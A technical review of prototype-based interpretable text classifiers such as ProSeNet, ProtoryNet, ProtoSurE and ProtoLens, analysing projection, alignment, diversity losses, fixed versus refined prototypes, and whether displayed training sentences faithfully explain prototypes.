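The theorem also assumes a slightly simpler network than the one Chen and colleagues trained. In the simpler network, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class. In theirs, the weights for other classes are −0.5 at the first projection, and only the later refitting pushes them towards 0.

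The theorem doesn't directly apply to text classifiers that use cosine similarity, because its proof relies on ProtoPNet's logarithmic score, but its limits on movement still give a sense of scale. In the six-sentence example, with vectors of length 1, projection moves the room prototype by 0.21. This is about two-thirds of the prototype's distance from the input at 15 degrees, which is 0.31, and far more than the theorem allows.

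### Keeping the link during further training

Projection makes a prototype match its sentence exactly, but if training continues, the next update can move the prototype away from that sentence. Ming and Qu project ProSeNet's prototypes every four epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) because searching the whole training set more often would take too much computation. If training stops between projections, the prototypes will be slightly away from the sentences displayed for them.

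ProtoryNet's projection schedule is unclear. Hong and colleagues write that they project every ten epochs, similarly to ProSeNet and ProtoPNet, but their printed algorithm has no projection step in the training loop. It finds the nearest sentences only at the end, after pruning and retraining. It also calculates each prototype's sentiment score as if the prototype were already the embedding of its nearest sentence, one line before it finds that sentence. The projection formula returns a sentence and does not replace the prototype vector.

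These versions would produce different models. Projecting regularly during training lets the rest of the network adapt to the new prototypes, whereas a single replacement at the end does not. Finding the sentences without replacing the vectors only labels the prototypes. Hong and colleagues have published their code, so anyone reusing ProtoryNet can check which version it runs.

Fanconi, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2023), in *This Reads Like That*, describe a training schedule that ends with each prototype exactly matching a training text. They train for 100 epochs and let the prototypes move freely for the first half. After that, they project each prototype onto the nearest training text of the same class every fifth epoch. For the last three epochs, they keep the projected prototypes fixed and train only the final layer.

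Their encoder is frozen throughout, which matters as much as fixing the prototypes. If the encoder kept learning, the displayed sentence's embedding would change while the stored prototype stayed the same. In the example, a prototype projected to 45 degrees would remain there while "The room was clean but tiny" moved to, say, 50 degrees, reopening the gap between them.

Ming and Qu solve this problem differently when users choose the prototypes themselves. ProSeNet lets a user create, revise or delete a prototype, and then fine-tunes the model. During fine-tuning, the text of each prototype stays the same, and the model recalculates the prototype's vector from that text with the updated encoder at every step, so the vector always represents the text.

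An exact match also allows word-level explanations. Each prototype in Fanconi and colleagues' method is the embedding of a known text, so they can delete words from that text and measure how its similarity to the input changes. They repeatedly remove the word whose deletion lowers the similarity most, until they have removed ten. They then highlight the smallest set of removed words that accounts for at least 75% of the total drop. The same prototype can have different words highlighted for different inputs. With a labelled prototype, this test would show which words affect the displayed sentence's similarity to the input, but the classifier doesn't use that similarity.

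### Shortening the displayed text

The nearest training text may contain words that have little to do with the prototype, so Ming and Qu also let ProSeNet project prototypes onto shortened versions of training texts. A 25-word review has more than 33 million shortened versions, too many to test, so they use beam search, which follows only a few promising candidates. The search starts with the three texts closest to the prototype, tries deleting one word at a time, keeps the three best results and repeats.

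On restaurant reviews, this shortened the average prototype from 20.1 to 15.1 words with no significant change in accuracy. It kept only "pizza is good but", "won't", "slow" and "not" from one review that praises the pizza and complains about the delivery. The prototype is then the exact embedding of the displayed words, but they no longer form a sentence that a customer wrote. Readers need to see that words are missing. ProSeNet's examples show this by printing the full text with the retained words in capitals.

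### Showing several neighbours

A single sentence has many properties, and a reader can't tell which of them the prototype reflects. A prototype represented by "The room was clean but tiny" might stand for rooms, cleanliness, size or mixed opinions. Showing several neighbouring sentences can narrow this down, because the reader can look for what they share.

The pizza review's neighbours in Ming and Qu's figure include a review that praises the service but calls the food bland, and one that praises the food but calls it overpriced. The topics differ, but each review starts with praise and turns to a complaint after "but". A reader who saw only the pizza review might have thought that the prototype was about slow delivery.

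A prototype's nearest neighbours can also be used to identify a poor prototype. Chen and colleagues found that when the image patches nearest to a prototype came from different classes, the prototype usually represented the background, and they could remove it automatically.

In these cases, the extra examples only help to describe a vector that the model would use anyway. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead changes the image classifier so that it learns concepts that several training patches represent together. A reader might see, for instance, that all the patches are the same shade of blue. These classifiers were about as accurate as versions with one patch per prototype.

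Adding neighbours to a labelled text prototype changes no predictions and takes little extra computation, since the search already ranks the sentences. But it gives the reader more to read, as twenty prototypes with three sentences each make sixty sentences.

### Alignment: move part of the way

Training can also keep prototypes near real sentences without placing them exactly on one, for example by adding a distance penalty to the training objective. The effect depends on the direction in which distance is measured. Hong and colleagues penalise the distance from each sentence to its nearest prototype, because prototypes otherwise tended to drift away from the sentences. This penalty doesn't affect a prototype that is never the nearest one to any sentence. Many of ProtoryNet's prototypes were in this position, so their nearest sentences could be far away. ProSeNet also penalises the distance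 from each prototype to its nearest training text, which pulls every prototype towards a real text.

Fanconi and colleagues tested a term of this second type and found that removing it did not reduce accuracy. They suspect their implementation was too strict, because it required each prototype to be close to a text in every small batch of training data rather than to a text anywhere in the training set.

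ProtoLens moves the prototypes directly. Wei and Zhu (2025), in *ProtoLens*, two of the three researchers behind ProtoSurE, designed it to compare prototypes with short spans of a text, but they align the prototypes with whole training sentences:

1. Embed all the training sentences and group them with k-means.
2. Keep the 50 sentences closest to each cluster centre as candidates.
3. For each prototype, find the three most similar candidates and calculate the mean of their embeddings, c.
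4. Move the prototype a limited distance towards c.

If d is the distance from the prototype p to c, and u is the direction from p to c as a vector of length 1, the new prototype is

p′ = ω(p + τu) + (1 − ω)c, where ω = sigmoid(γ(d − τ))

The threshold τ roughly limits how far the prototype moves. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and γ controls how steeply. When the prototype is far from c, ω is close to 1 and the prototype moves by about τ. When it is well within τ of c, ω is close to 0 and the prototype lands close to c. With a small γ, the prototype can move slightly further than τ, or overshoot c when c is nearby, by at most about 0.28/γ in either case.

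In the six-sentence example, the three candidates most similar to the prototype at 33 degrees are the three room sentences. Their mean is the old centroid, at 25 degrees. If the prototype has length 1, it is 0.14 away from this mean. With a threshold of 0.1 and a large γ, one alignment step moves the prototype to about 27 degrees, and a second would move it to 25 if training did not move it in between. Its nearest sentence is "Very clean bathroom" again.

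Here, alignment has undone most of the change that training made to the prototype. Whether this helps or harms a real classifier depends on why training moved the prototype. However, *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning* (Wei and Zhu, 2024), the preprint of the ProtoLens paper, reports accuracy 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points higher with alignment than without.

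Like a centroid, the mean of three sentence embeddings is usually not the embedding of any sentence, so no single sentence fully represents even a prototype that lies exactly at c. ProtoLens shows three sentences for each prototype instead of one. For one prototype learned from film reviews, all three praise the actors.

Showing all three sentences has an advantage that showing only the nearest one lacks. If the sentence embeddings have length 1, the similarity of an input x to their mean is

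cos(x, c) = [cos(x, s₁) + cos(x, s₂) + cos(x, s₃)] / (3‖c‖)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ stand for the three embeddings. The input at 15 degrees has similarities of 0.996, 0.996 and 0.866 to the room sentences, an average of 0.953. Dividing by the mean's length of 0.967 gives 0.985, exactly its similarity to a prototype at 25 degrees. The displayed sentences can thus account for the whole number, but only while the prototype is on the mean. After a partial move or another training update, the equation is only approximate.

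### Which sentences may a prototype use?

The designer decides which candidate sentences each method searches. ProtoPNet, Proto-lm and *This Reads Like That* assign each prototype to a class and search only that class. This prevents a negative review from illustrating evidence for "positive", which would be confusing. ProSeNet searches all the training texts.

Suppose again that "The room was clean but tiny" is the only room sentence from a negative review, and that the prototype at 33 degrees belongs to the positive class. If prototypes can only be linked to sentences from their own class, this one is linked to "Very clean bathroom", which is 13 degrees away instead of 12. The restriction makes little difference here, but a positive prototype at 42 degrees would be linked to a sentence 22 degrees away instead of 3. With projection, this larger distance also means a larger change to the model.

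Where only whole reviews have labels, though, a complaint from a positive review could still illustrate a positive prototype.

Duplicates are another problem. Ming and Qu found that ProSeNet often learned nearly identical prototypes once it had more than two or three times as many prototypes as classes. They added a penalty for every pair of prototypes closer together than a minimum distance:

Σ_{i<j} max(0, d_min − ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖)²

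This pushes the vectors apart, but two distinct vectors can still share a nearest sentence. Prototypes at 17 and 30 degrees would both get the label "Very clean bathroom". For an input at 45 degrees, the explanation would list that sentence twice, with similarities of 0.88 and 0.97, and a reader could not tell why the similarities differ. If the designer projects both prototypes, they become identical. In a classifier that adds up weighted similarities, the designer can then merge them and add their weights without changing predictions any further.

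Another remedy is to assign each sentence to only one prototype. The prototype at 17 degrees would keep "Very clean bathroom", and the one at 30 degrees would get "The room was clean but tiny". That sentence is 15 degrees away instead of 10, so the second prototype's label would fit less well.

Training choices also affect how often prototypes share a text. In Proto-lm, the setting K controls how many prototypes each training text pulls towards itself. Xie and colleagues trained models with 1,000 prototypes on two sentiment datasets and counted the prototypes that did not share their nearest text with any other prototype. The proportion was highest with K = 1 and fell considerably as K increased, while accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that a model can predict well without unique prototypes, even though people learn less from a list with many repeats.

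Repeated sentences in the training data cause a similar problem when an explanation shows several neighbours. In one example from the ProtoLens preprint, two of the three sentences shown for a prototype are identical. The reader gets two different examples instead of three, and if the mean includes both copies, that sentence counts twice. Removing exact duplicates before the search prevents this.

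Prototype explanations can also expose private information because they quote training data word for word. A sentence from a customer complaint or a medical note, for example, could identify the person it describes. Wei and Zhu state that the public review datasets they used contain no personally identifiable information, but a company that trains a classifier on its own records can't assume the same about its data. They also warn that biases in the training data can appear in the prototypes, and they recommend careful data selection and continued monitoring.

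With labelling, the designer can replace an unsuitable sentence with the next nearest one without changing any predictions. Projection makes the sentence's embedding part of the classifier, so hiding the text would leave that embedding in place. Choosing another sentence would move the prototype, and the designer would have to refit the class weights and test the model again. Screening the candidates before projection is therefore easier. ProtoLens's shortlist makes this manageable, since ten clusters give at most 500 sentences to read. The designer can also write a harmless replacement and use its embedding as the prototype, as ProSeNet allows, provided the explanation does not present it as a real training example.

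## Should prototypes stay fixed or be refined during training?

Clustering gives each prototype a starting vector. The designer can keep that vector fixed and train only the layers around it, or refine it by training its coordinates along with the class weights. ProtoSurE can work either way. Wei and colleagues prefer refined prototypes because they bring the surrogate's predictions closer to those of the language model. But refined prototypes may not give better explanations, since a prototype that best separates two classes can be far from any real sentence.

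### What a prototype gains by moving

A fixed prototype stays in the middle of a group of sentences that the encoder treats as similar, so the sentence displayed for it is usually typical of that group. The designer can read all of these sentences before training starts. Because k-means uses only the texts, surrogates for several language models can share one set of fixed prototypes. A reader could then compare how much weight two models give to "Very clean bathroom". Refined prototypes would differ between surrogates, because each set would adapt to a different model's predictions.

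Fixed prototypes also reduce the risk of overfitting. Refining twenty prototypes with 768 coordinates each means adjusting 15,360 numbers, which is a lot to fit to 1,024 training texts.

The argument for refinement is that clustering ignores the labels. In the six-sentence example, the room prototype starts at 25 degrees. Suppose again that "Very clean bathroom", at 20 degrees, comes from a positive review and "The room was clean but tiny", at 45 degrees, from a negative one. The prototype is very similar to both and hardly distinguishes them. Turning it away from the negative sentence increases the difference:

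| Prototype's angle | Similarity to "Very clean bathroom" | Similarity to "The room was clean but tiny" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | 0.996 | 0.940 | 0.06 |
| 0° | 0.940 | 0.707 | 0.23 |
| −30° | 0.643 | 0.259 | 0.38 |
| −57.5° | 0.216 | −0.216 | 0.43 |

For two sentence embeddings a and b of length 1, their similarities to a prototype differ by (a − b) · p̂, where p̂ is the prototype scaled to length 1. This difference is largest when the prototype points in the direction a − b, which is −57.5 degrees here. At that angle, the prototype measures a contrast between the two sentences and resembles neither. Its nearest training sentence is "The room was spotless", with a similarity of only 0.38, but labelling would still display it.

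Class weights can make up for a poorly placed prototype. With a class weight nearly eight times as large, a prototype left at 25 degrees separates the two sentences' class scores as much as one at −57.5 degrees would. But the explanation then depends on the difference between similarities of 0.996 and 0.940, which a reader would probably take for equally good matches.

A moderate move can therefore help the reader as well as the classifier. At 0 degrees, the prototype is only 10 degrees from "The room was spotless", and the difference between the positive and negative sentences is four times what it was at the start. But the classification loss alone does not keep the prototype near a sentence, so it can move too far away if training continues.

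### A fixed prototype among moving sentences

Keeping a prototype's vector fixed preserves its meaning only if the sentence embeddings also stay fixed. Suppose the room prototype stays at 25 degrees while training changes the encoder. "The room was spotless" moves from 10 to 0 degrees, "Very clean bathroom" from 20 to 8, and "The room was clean but tiny" from 45 to 40. The prototype's nearest sentence changes from "Very clean bathroom", now 17 degrees away, to "The room was clean but tiny", now 15 degrees away. The centre of the three room sentences has moved to about 16 degrees, so the prototype is no longer at the centre of its cluster.

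An encoder can stay frozen and the same thing can still happen, if a trainable layer lies between it and the prototypes. ProtoSurE has such a layer. It takes the encoder's vector for each token (a word or part of a word), mixes these vectors by self-attention, and averages the results into a sentence embedding. In the standard design, self-attention multiplies each token vector by a learned matrix W. If x is the weighted average of the token vectors, the sentence embedding is Wx, and its similarity to a prototype p is

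cos(Wx, p) = x · (Wᵀp) / (‖Wx‖ ‖p‖)

The numerator is the same whether W transforms the sentence or its transpose Wᵀ transforms the prototype. If W just rotates every sentence 8 degrees clockwise, the similarities change exactly as if every prototype had rotated 8 degrees anticlockwise. Training W around fixed prototypes can therefore do much of what refinement does, but W must apply the same transformation to every sentence, while refinement can move each prototype separately.

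Neither version of the ProtoSurE paper states which parts of the model are trained. Wei and colleagues chose among learning rates of 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02, and the smallest of these is twenty times the highest rate Wei and Zhu tried for ProtoLens. Rates that high usually damage a pretrained encoder, so ProtoSurE's encoder probably stayed frozen while the attention layer was trained. It is also unclear whether k-means runs on sentence embeddings from before or after the attention layer. If it runs on those from before, a "fixed" prototype is the centre of a cluster in a space that the classifier doesn't use. The conference version links to the code, where a reader can check these points before calling ProtoSurE's prototypes fixed.

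Hong and colleagues trained one version of ProtoryNet with a frozen encoder and another in which the encoder kept learning. The second took about three times as long to train but was more accurate on all six datasets, by 1.2 points on hotel reviews and 11 points on Rotten Tomatoes.

The printed algorithm refines the prototypes whether or not the encoder is frozen, but the parameter count doesn't fit that. Hong and colleagues count 68,000 parameters outside the encoder for a model with 200 prototypes, and state that the frozen version trains less than 0.03% as many parameters as the other. Yet 200 prototypes of 512 coordinates each contain 102,400 numbers. Either the count leaves out the prototypes, or the frozen version didn't train them. If it didn't, part of the unfrozen version's gain would come from refining the prototypes and not from training the encoder.

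### Keeping refined prototypes near sentences

Designers who refine prototypes usually add terms to the training objective that limit the prototypes' positions. ProtoryNet and ProtoSurE both have a term that links prototypes to sentences, but they measure the link in opposite directions.

Hong and colleagues call theirs the prototypicality loss. It is the average distance from a sentence to its nearest prototype:

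L = (1/M) Σₛ minₖ ‖e(s) − pₖ‖

Here M is the number of training sentences. Wei and colleagues instead start from each of the P prototypes and find its most similar sentence:

L = −(1/P) Σₖ maxₛ sim(h(s), pₖ)

where h(s) is the sentence embedding that the classifier uses. The minus sign means that training raises these similarities. Wei and colleagues write that this term encourages each prototype to match at least one training sentence.

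The six sentences show what each term allows. All vectors have length 1, and sim is cosine similarity, as in the classifier.

| Position of prototypes | Average distance from a sentence to its nearest prototype | Average similarity of a prototype to its nearest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 25° and 115° | 0.23 | 0.996 |
| 10° and 20° | 0.80 | 1.000 |
| 25°, 115° and 250° | 0.23 | 0.52 |

Prototypes at 10 and 20 degrees both lie exactly on room sentences, so ProtoSurE's term gives them a perfect score. But every service sentence is at least 80 degrees from either prototype, and the classifier would have to describe it by its similarity to two sentences about clean rooms. ProtoryNet's term strongly penalises this arrangement. Adding a third prototype at 250 degrees, which is 115 degrees from the closest sentence, would not change ProtoryNet's term, but ProtoSurE's term would penalise it.

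ProSeNet uses a loss term in each direction, which rules out both failures. A designer who has to choose one could pick the term that protects the accuracy of what the explanation shows, which is ProtoSurE's for a list of prototype sentences and ProtoryNet's for the match between a new sentence and its prototype.

Both terms are also weak at the settings used. In the earlier example, the room prototype moves from 25 to −57.5 degrees, and its best similarity to a sentence falls from 0.996 to 0.383. With 20 prototypes and ProtoSurE's weight of 0.1, this adds 0.003 to the training objective. The classification loss falls by the same amount if the average probability of the correct label rises from 90% to about 90.3%. With 100 prototypes, the same move adds only 0.0006, because the term averages over the prototypes.

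ProtoryNet's weight for this term is 0.0001, so the same move in the six-sentence example with two prototypes would add about 0.00005. Hong and colleagues still credit the term with preventing drift and overfitting, but they don't report how far the prototypes drifted with or without it. Their sensitivity test on hotel reviews combined five weights for this term with five for the diversity term, including zero for each. Accuracy was high throughout and best at small nonzero weights. This suggests that the terms don't harm predictions, but it doesn't show that they keep prototypes readable.

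In ProtoryNet, the classification and prototypicality losses do not move a prototype that is not the nearest one to any sentence. Such a prototype can still become active again if the diversity term moves it, if changes to the encoder bring a sentence closer to it, or if the projection step, which Hong and colleagues describe as running every ten epochs, places it on a training sentence.

### Keeping refined prototypes apart

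ProtoryNet, ProtoSurE and ProtoLens each use a diversity term to stop refined prototypes from becoming duplicates, but each term has a weakness that shows up in simple arrangements of prototypes.

ProtoryNet's term depends only on d_min, the distance between the two closest prototypes:

L = sigmoid(δ − d_min)

Hong and colleagues set the minimum distance δ to 1. The term is then 0.73 when two prototypes coincide, 0.5 at the minimum distance and 0.27 at a distance of 2, the furthest apart that two vectors of length 1 can be. The sigmoid is too gradual to bring the term to zero beyond the minimum distance, contrary to what the paper says. Training therefore keeps separating the closest pair even after they are more than δ apart, which fits their suspicion that the term drives surplus prototypes away from the sentences.

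ProtoSurE's term is the average size of the dot product between two prototypes:

L = average of |pᵢ · pⱼ| over all pairs

A dot product depends on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them, but the classifier uses only the angle. If every prototype shrinks to a tenth of its length, the dot-product term falls to a hundredth of its value while the cosines stay the same. No other term in the objective penalizes this shrinkage if sim in the coverage term is cosine similarity.

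When two prototypes are nearly identical, plain gradient descent also reduces the term mainly by shrinking them. The term pushes pᵢ in the direction opposite to pⱼ. If the two point 10 degrees apart, 98% of the size of that push goes into shortening pᵢ and only 17% into turning it (the two parts are at right angles, so they don't add up to 100%). The term therefore does least to separate the prototypes that are most alike. Wei and colleagues don't report the lengths of the trained prototypes, so it is unclear whether they shrank. Scaling each prototype to length 1 before taking the dot product would remove the problem.

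The absolute value also makes the term smallest when prototypes are at right angles, and it penalises two opposite prototypes as heavily as two identical ones. A 768-dimensional embedding can contain at most 768 vectors at right angles to one another, so the largest model in the conference version, with 4,000 prototypes, could never bring the term to zero by changing their directions.

ProtoLens has a different problem. In the preprint, Wei and Zhu define the diversity loss as

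L = Σ_{i≠j} (1 − cos(pᵢ, pⱼ))

Wei and Zhu add this sum to the objective and write that minimising it maintains a diverse set of prototypes. But the sum reaches its minimum, zero, when all the prototypes point in the same direction, so minimising it would draw them together. In the published version, they subtract the sum and write that they maximise it. The results of the ablation tests, in which they remove one part of the model, are the same in both versions, so the error was probably in the printed formula and not in the code that produced the results.

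The corrected term still doesn't prevent duplicates. With K prototypes, it works out as

Σ_{i≠j} (1 − cos(pᵢ, pⱼ)) = K² − ‖Σₖ p̂ₖ‖²

It reaches its maximum, K², whenever the prototypes' directions cancel out. Four prototypes pointing east, north, west and south reach this maximum, and so do two identical ones pointing east with two identical ones pointing west.

| Four prototypes | ProtoryNet's term (lower is better) | ProtoSurE's term (lower is better) | ProtoLens's term (higher is better) |
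|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All at 0°, a tenth as long | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Two at 0°, two at 180° | 0.73 | 1.00 | 16 |
| 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° | 0.40 | 0.33 | 16 |

Prototypes could plausibly form two groups of duplicates in sentiment analysis, where the classification loss is also lower when prototypes lie on opposite sides. ProtoLens's term sums over all pairs instead of averaging them, so its influence grows with the square of the number of prototypes. At the weight of 0.001 that Wei and Zhu use, the term can change the objective by at most 0.1 with 10 prototypes, but by up to 10 with 100. For comparison, a two-class model that guesses at random has a classification loss of 0.69.

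Despite this weakness, the term seems to help predictions. Removing it lowered ProtoLens's accuracy on all five datasets in the ablation, from 1.1 points on Amazon to 3.1 on Yelp. Wei and Zhu attribute the drop to redundant prototypes, but they don't count duplicates with and without the term.

### What refinement adds to ProtoSurE's agreement

Wei and colleagues compared fixed and refined prototypes by training surrogates for four language models on three datasets and measuring agreement. Each cell gives the percentage agreement with fixed prototypes, then with refined ones.

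| Language model | Hotel reviews | Encyclopedia entries | Consumer complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.9 → 98.4 | 89.5 → 91.0 | 81.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3 → 90.7 | 69.8 → 71.7 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.5 → 99.0 | 93.8 → 94.7 | 85.6 → 87.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 98.1 → 98.7 | 86.2 → 87.5 | 83.5 → 84.6 |

Refining the prototypes during training raised agreement in all twelve cells, by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, with an average of 1.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, average agreement over the three datasets rose from 89.7% to 90.9%.

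The absolute gains from refinement were smallest on hotel reviews because little disagreement remained there. Refinement eliminated 13% to 33% of the remaining disagreements on hotel reviews, compared with 6% to 15% on the other two datasets. This difference fits the argument about labels, since subject and class coincide more closely in encyclopedia entries than in reviews.

The individual gains are hard to assess because Wei and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars and don't give the size of the test set. If they trained on 1,024 of the 2,000 texts for each cell and tested on the rest, a gain of 0.5 points is about five texts and a gain of 1.9 points about nineteen. Gains in all twelve cells would be very unlikely if refinement made no difference and the cells were independent, but the cells probably share many texts and certainly share a training procedure.

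The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because other tables in the preprint give different figures for what appears to be the same complete model. For Llama-3.2-3B on consumer complaints, agreement with refined prototypes is 80.1% in this experiment and in the main results, but 87.4% in the comparison of encoders and in the test of word-level weights. That 7.3-point difference is almost four times the largest gain from refinement. For the same model on encyclopedia entries, the main results give 70.2% instead of 71.7%, which would reduce the largest gain from 1.9 points to 0.4. Different settings could account for these discrepancies, but the preprint doesn't mention any.

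The experiment also doesn't show whether a designer needs refinement to get these gains. ProtoSurE's prototypes combine into one vector v_c per class, and fixing them limits which vectors are possible. Refinement loosens that limit, but so does adding more fixed prototypes. The advantage of refinement should therefore shrink as the number of prototypes grows, and the designer would have to choose between a few refined prototypes and a larger number of fixed ones. Wei and colleagues don't say how many prototypes they used in this comparison, and they don't repeat it with different numbers of prototypes. If the attention layer is also trained, the limit is looser still, which might be one reason fixed prototypes performed only slightly worse.

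### Alignment, borrowed prototypes and late freezing

Experiments with other classifiers bear on parts of the question. Wei and Zhu removed alignment from ProtoLens, so that its prototypes could move without a regular pull towards training sentences. Accuracy fell on all five datasets:

| Dataset | With alignment | Without alignment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.3 | 88.6 | 1.7 |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 92.7 | 1.0 |
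| Yelp | 96.2 | 94.3 | 1.9 |
| Hotel | 96.3 | 95.3 | 1.0 |
| Steam | 93.1 | 92.3 | 0.8 |

This goes against the idea that keeping prototypes near sentences has to reduce accuracy. Like the ProtoSurE experiment, this one has no repeated runs or error bars. Yelp has 30,000 test reviews, so the choice of test reviews is very unlikely to have produced the 1.9-point gap, but variation between training runs might account for part of it.

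The ProtoLens ablation compares guided and unguided movement of prototypes. Both versions refine their prototypes, so it doesn't test fixed ones. Wei and Zhu don't describe where the prototypes start. If they start at random, alignment may help mainly by bringing them into the region where the sentences lie. Clustering does this for ProtoSurE before training begins, so alignment might then add little to a system that starts from cluster centres.

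Wei and Zhu also tested ProtoLens on hotel reviews with prototypes it had learned from other datasets. Accuracy was 95.4% with prototypes from Yelp and 94.3% with prototypes from Amazon, compared with 96.3% with prototypes learned from the hotel reviews. Prototypes learned from the hotel reviews without alignment reached 95.3%, about the same as those from Yelp. Wei and Zhu present this as evidence that the prototypes capture patterns shared by different kinds of review. It may also mean that accuracy doesn't depend much on where the prototypes are, since the other layers can adapt to them. Wei and Zhu don't specify which layers they retrained, or whether the prototypes from Yelp and Amazon stayed fixed.

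Hong and colleagues froze ProtoryNet's prototypes after pruning, without losing accuracy. These prototypes had already trained together with the encoder, so the result shows that prototypes don't need to keep moving once training has put them in good positions. It doesn't test prototypes fixed at cluster centres from the start.

Late freezing has a practical advantage over early freezing because the sentence nearest to each prototype can no longer change while the final layers train. The designer can therefore inspect these sentences before deciding on the class weights. Fanconi and colleagues' training schedule ends in a similar way. Neither they nor Hong and colleagues compared cluster centres that stay fixed throughout with prototypes that train first and freeze later.

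### Why accuracy figures from different papers don't settle it

Comparing the accuracy of whole systems doesn't reliably show whether prototypes should be refined during training. Wei and Zhu report that on every dataset, ProtoLens, which uses alignment, is more accurate than ProtoryNet, which doesn't. But on the five review datasets that both papers use, their figures for ProtoryNet are identical to those Hong and colleagues published for the version with a frozen encoder. The version with a trained encoder did considerably better.

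| Dataset | ProtoryNet, frozen encoder | ProtoryNet, trained encoder | ProtoLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Amazon | 89.0 | 91.8 | 93.7 |
| Yelp | 94.1 | 96.2 | 96.2 |
| Hotel | 94.9 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| Steam | 87.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

ProtoLens scores 1.4 to 5.5 points higher than the frozen version. Compared with the trained version, it scores lower on IMDB, the same on Yelp, and 0.2 to 1.9 points higher on the other datasets. The paper doesn't report whether ProtoLens's own encoder was trained, but its learning rates, between 0.00001 and 0.0001, are typical of encoder training. If the encoder was trained, the trained version (middle column) is the fairer comparison.

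The systems also start from different encoders. ProtoryNet uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and ProtoLens uses MPNet in its main results. When Wei and Zhu replaced MPNet with bge-m3, ProtoLens's accuracy on IMDB rose from 90.3% to 92.4%, while with T5 it was 89.7%. The gain from bge-m3 is larger than the 1.7 points from alignment on the same dataset, and it puts ProtoLens ahead of the trained ProtoryNet. Because the ranking depends on the encoder, it can't be used to determine which treatment of prototypes works best.

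Comparisons with ProtoSurE are even less informative, because its percentages measure agreement with a language model's predictions, while the ProtoryNet and ProtoLens figures measure agreement with the dataset's labels. A surrogate that faithfully copied a poor classifier would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

### What the agreement scores leave out

In the preprint, Wei and colleagues write that the refined prototypes "maintain interpretability" while matching the language model better, and they repeat the claim in the conference version. But the update experiment measures only agreement with the language model, and a prototype can improve agreement while moving away from every sentence, as the one at −57.5 degrees would.

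A designer can measure some effects of refinement without human participants. For each prototype, the designer can record its similarity to the nearest training sentence before and after refinement, and whether that sentence has changed. Counting the prototypes that share a nearest sentence would show whether the diversity term works. If a typical prototype's similarity fell from 0.95 to 0.93, its nearest sentence would still describe it almost as well. If it fell to 0.4, the sentence would be a poor description, even if agreement had risen by two points. When the attention layer or the encoder is trained, the designer should make the same measurements for fixed prototypes, because the sentence embeddings change too.

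The closest existing evidence comes from Han and colleagues' detector of machine-written text. Training either made the differences in writing style between prototypes clearer or almost erased them, depending on the objective. Because training also changed the encoder, the results don't show how much of the change came from moving the prototypes.

A designer could measure how much readability reduces agreement by comparing surrogates with fixed prototypes, refined prototypes, and refined prototypes that are projected onto training sentences before the class weights are refitted. For Llama-3.1-8B, refinement raised agreement by 1.2 points on average. If projection reduced that gain by 0.3 points, the surrogate would keep most of the improvement, and each displayed sentence would exactly match its prototype. If projection eliminated the gain, the improvement would have come from positions that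 no single training sentence can represent.

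## Does the nearest training sentence show what the prototype responds to?

The training sentence displayed for a prototype can mislead a reader in two ways. It may be so far from the prototype that the two have little in common, or it may be close but resemble the prototype in a different respect from the one the reader notices. For example, a reader may take "Very clean bathroom" to mean that the prototype responds to cleanliness, when it might respond equally to any sentence about bathrooms. A designer can detect the first problem just by calculating the distance between the sentence and the prototype. The second is harder to detect because it requires comparing the encoder's similarity scores with people's judgements.

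### Is the sentence close enough?

In an earlier example, an input scored 0.951 against a prototype but only 0.866 against the sentence displayed for that prototype. A designer can run three tests on any model of this kind to see how serious such gaps are.

The distance test compares a prototype's distance to its nearest training sentence with the typical distance between a training sentence and its own nearest neighbour. The comparison is necessary because some encoders give almost any two sentences a high similarity score, so a raw score of 0.8 means little by itself. In the six-sentence example, the median distance between a sentence and its nearest neighbour is 10 degrees, so a prototype 5 degrees from its nearest sentence is close and one 67.5 degrees away is not.

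Cluster centres pass this test too easily. Suppose a cluster has 100 sentences and every pair has a similarity of 0.5. The similarity of the centroid to each sentence is then

√[(1 + 99 × 0.5) / 100] = 0.71

The displayed sentence represents the cluster no better than any of the cluster's other 99 sentences would, even though the centroid is closer to it than any two sentences in the cluster are to each other.

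The margin test can reveal this. The margin is the prototype's similarity to its nearest sentence minus its similarity to the second nearest. The margin is zero in the cluster of 100, so the choice of sentence there is arbitrary. A small margin is not a problem if the two sentences say nearly the same thing, so the designer has to read both.

The replacement test measures how predictions change when the displayed sentence stands in for the prototype. In a copy of the model, the designer replaces the prototype's vector with the sentence's embedding, leaves everything else unchanged and counts the test texts whose predicted class changes. This is projection without retraining afterwards.

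The classifier described earlier labels a sentence "room" or "service" according to which of two prototypes it is more similar to, and the service prototype is at 115 degrees. The last column of this table shows which inputs between 0 and 180 degrees change class when we replace the room prototype with its nearest training sentence.

| Room prototype | Nearest sentence | Distance | Margin | Inputs that change class |
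|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25° | "Very clean bathroom" (20°) | 5° | 0.03 | 67.5° to 70° |
| 33° | "The room was clean but tiny" (45°) | 12° | 0.004 | 74° to 80° |
| −57.5° | "The room was spotless" (10°) | 67.5° | 0.17 | 28.75° to 62.5° |

The prototype at −57.5 degrees has the widest margin, but its nearest training sentence represents it worst, so a wide margin is reassuring only if the distance between the prototype and that sentence is small. Replacing this prototype also changes the class of the training sentence "The room was clean but tiny" from "service" to "room".

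In a model with 100 prototypes, replacing one with its nearest training sentence may change no predictions because that prototype contributes so little. As a control, the designer can repeat the test with a randomly chosen training sentence. If the random sentence changes 3% of predictions and the nearest one changes 0.2%, the nearest sentence is a good substitute for the prototype. If both change 0.1%, the test doesn't distinguish a good substitute from a bad one. Replacing all the prototypes at once is also worthwhile, since small changes can add up.

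### What published systems report

Wei and colleagues report none of these tests in the ProtoSurE preprint. Their case studies give similarities of up to 0.91 between a review's sentences and the prototypes, but they don't report the similarity between each prototype and the training sentence that represents it. A reader needs both to judge the explanation.

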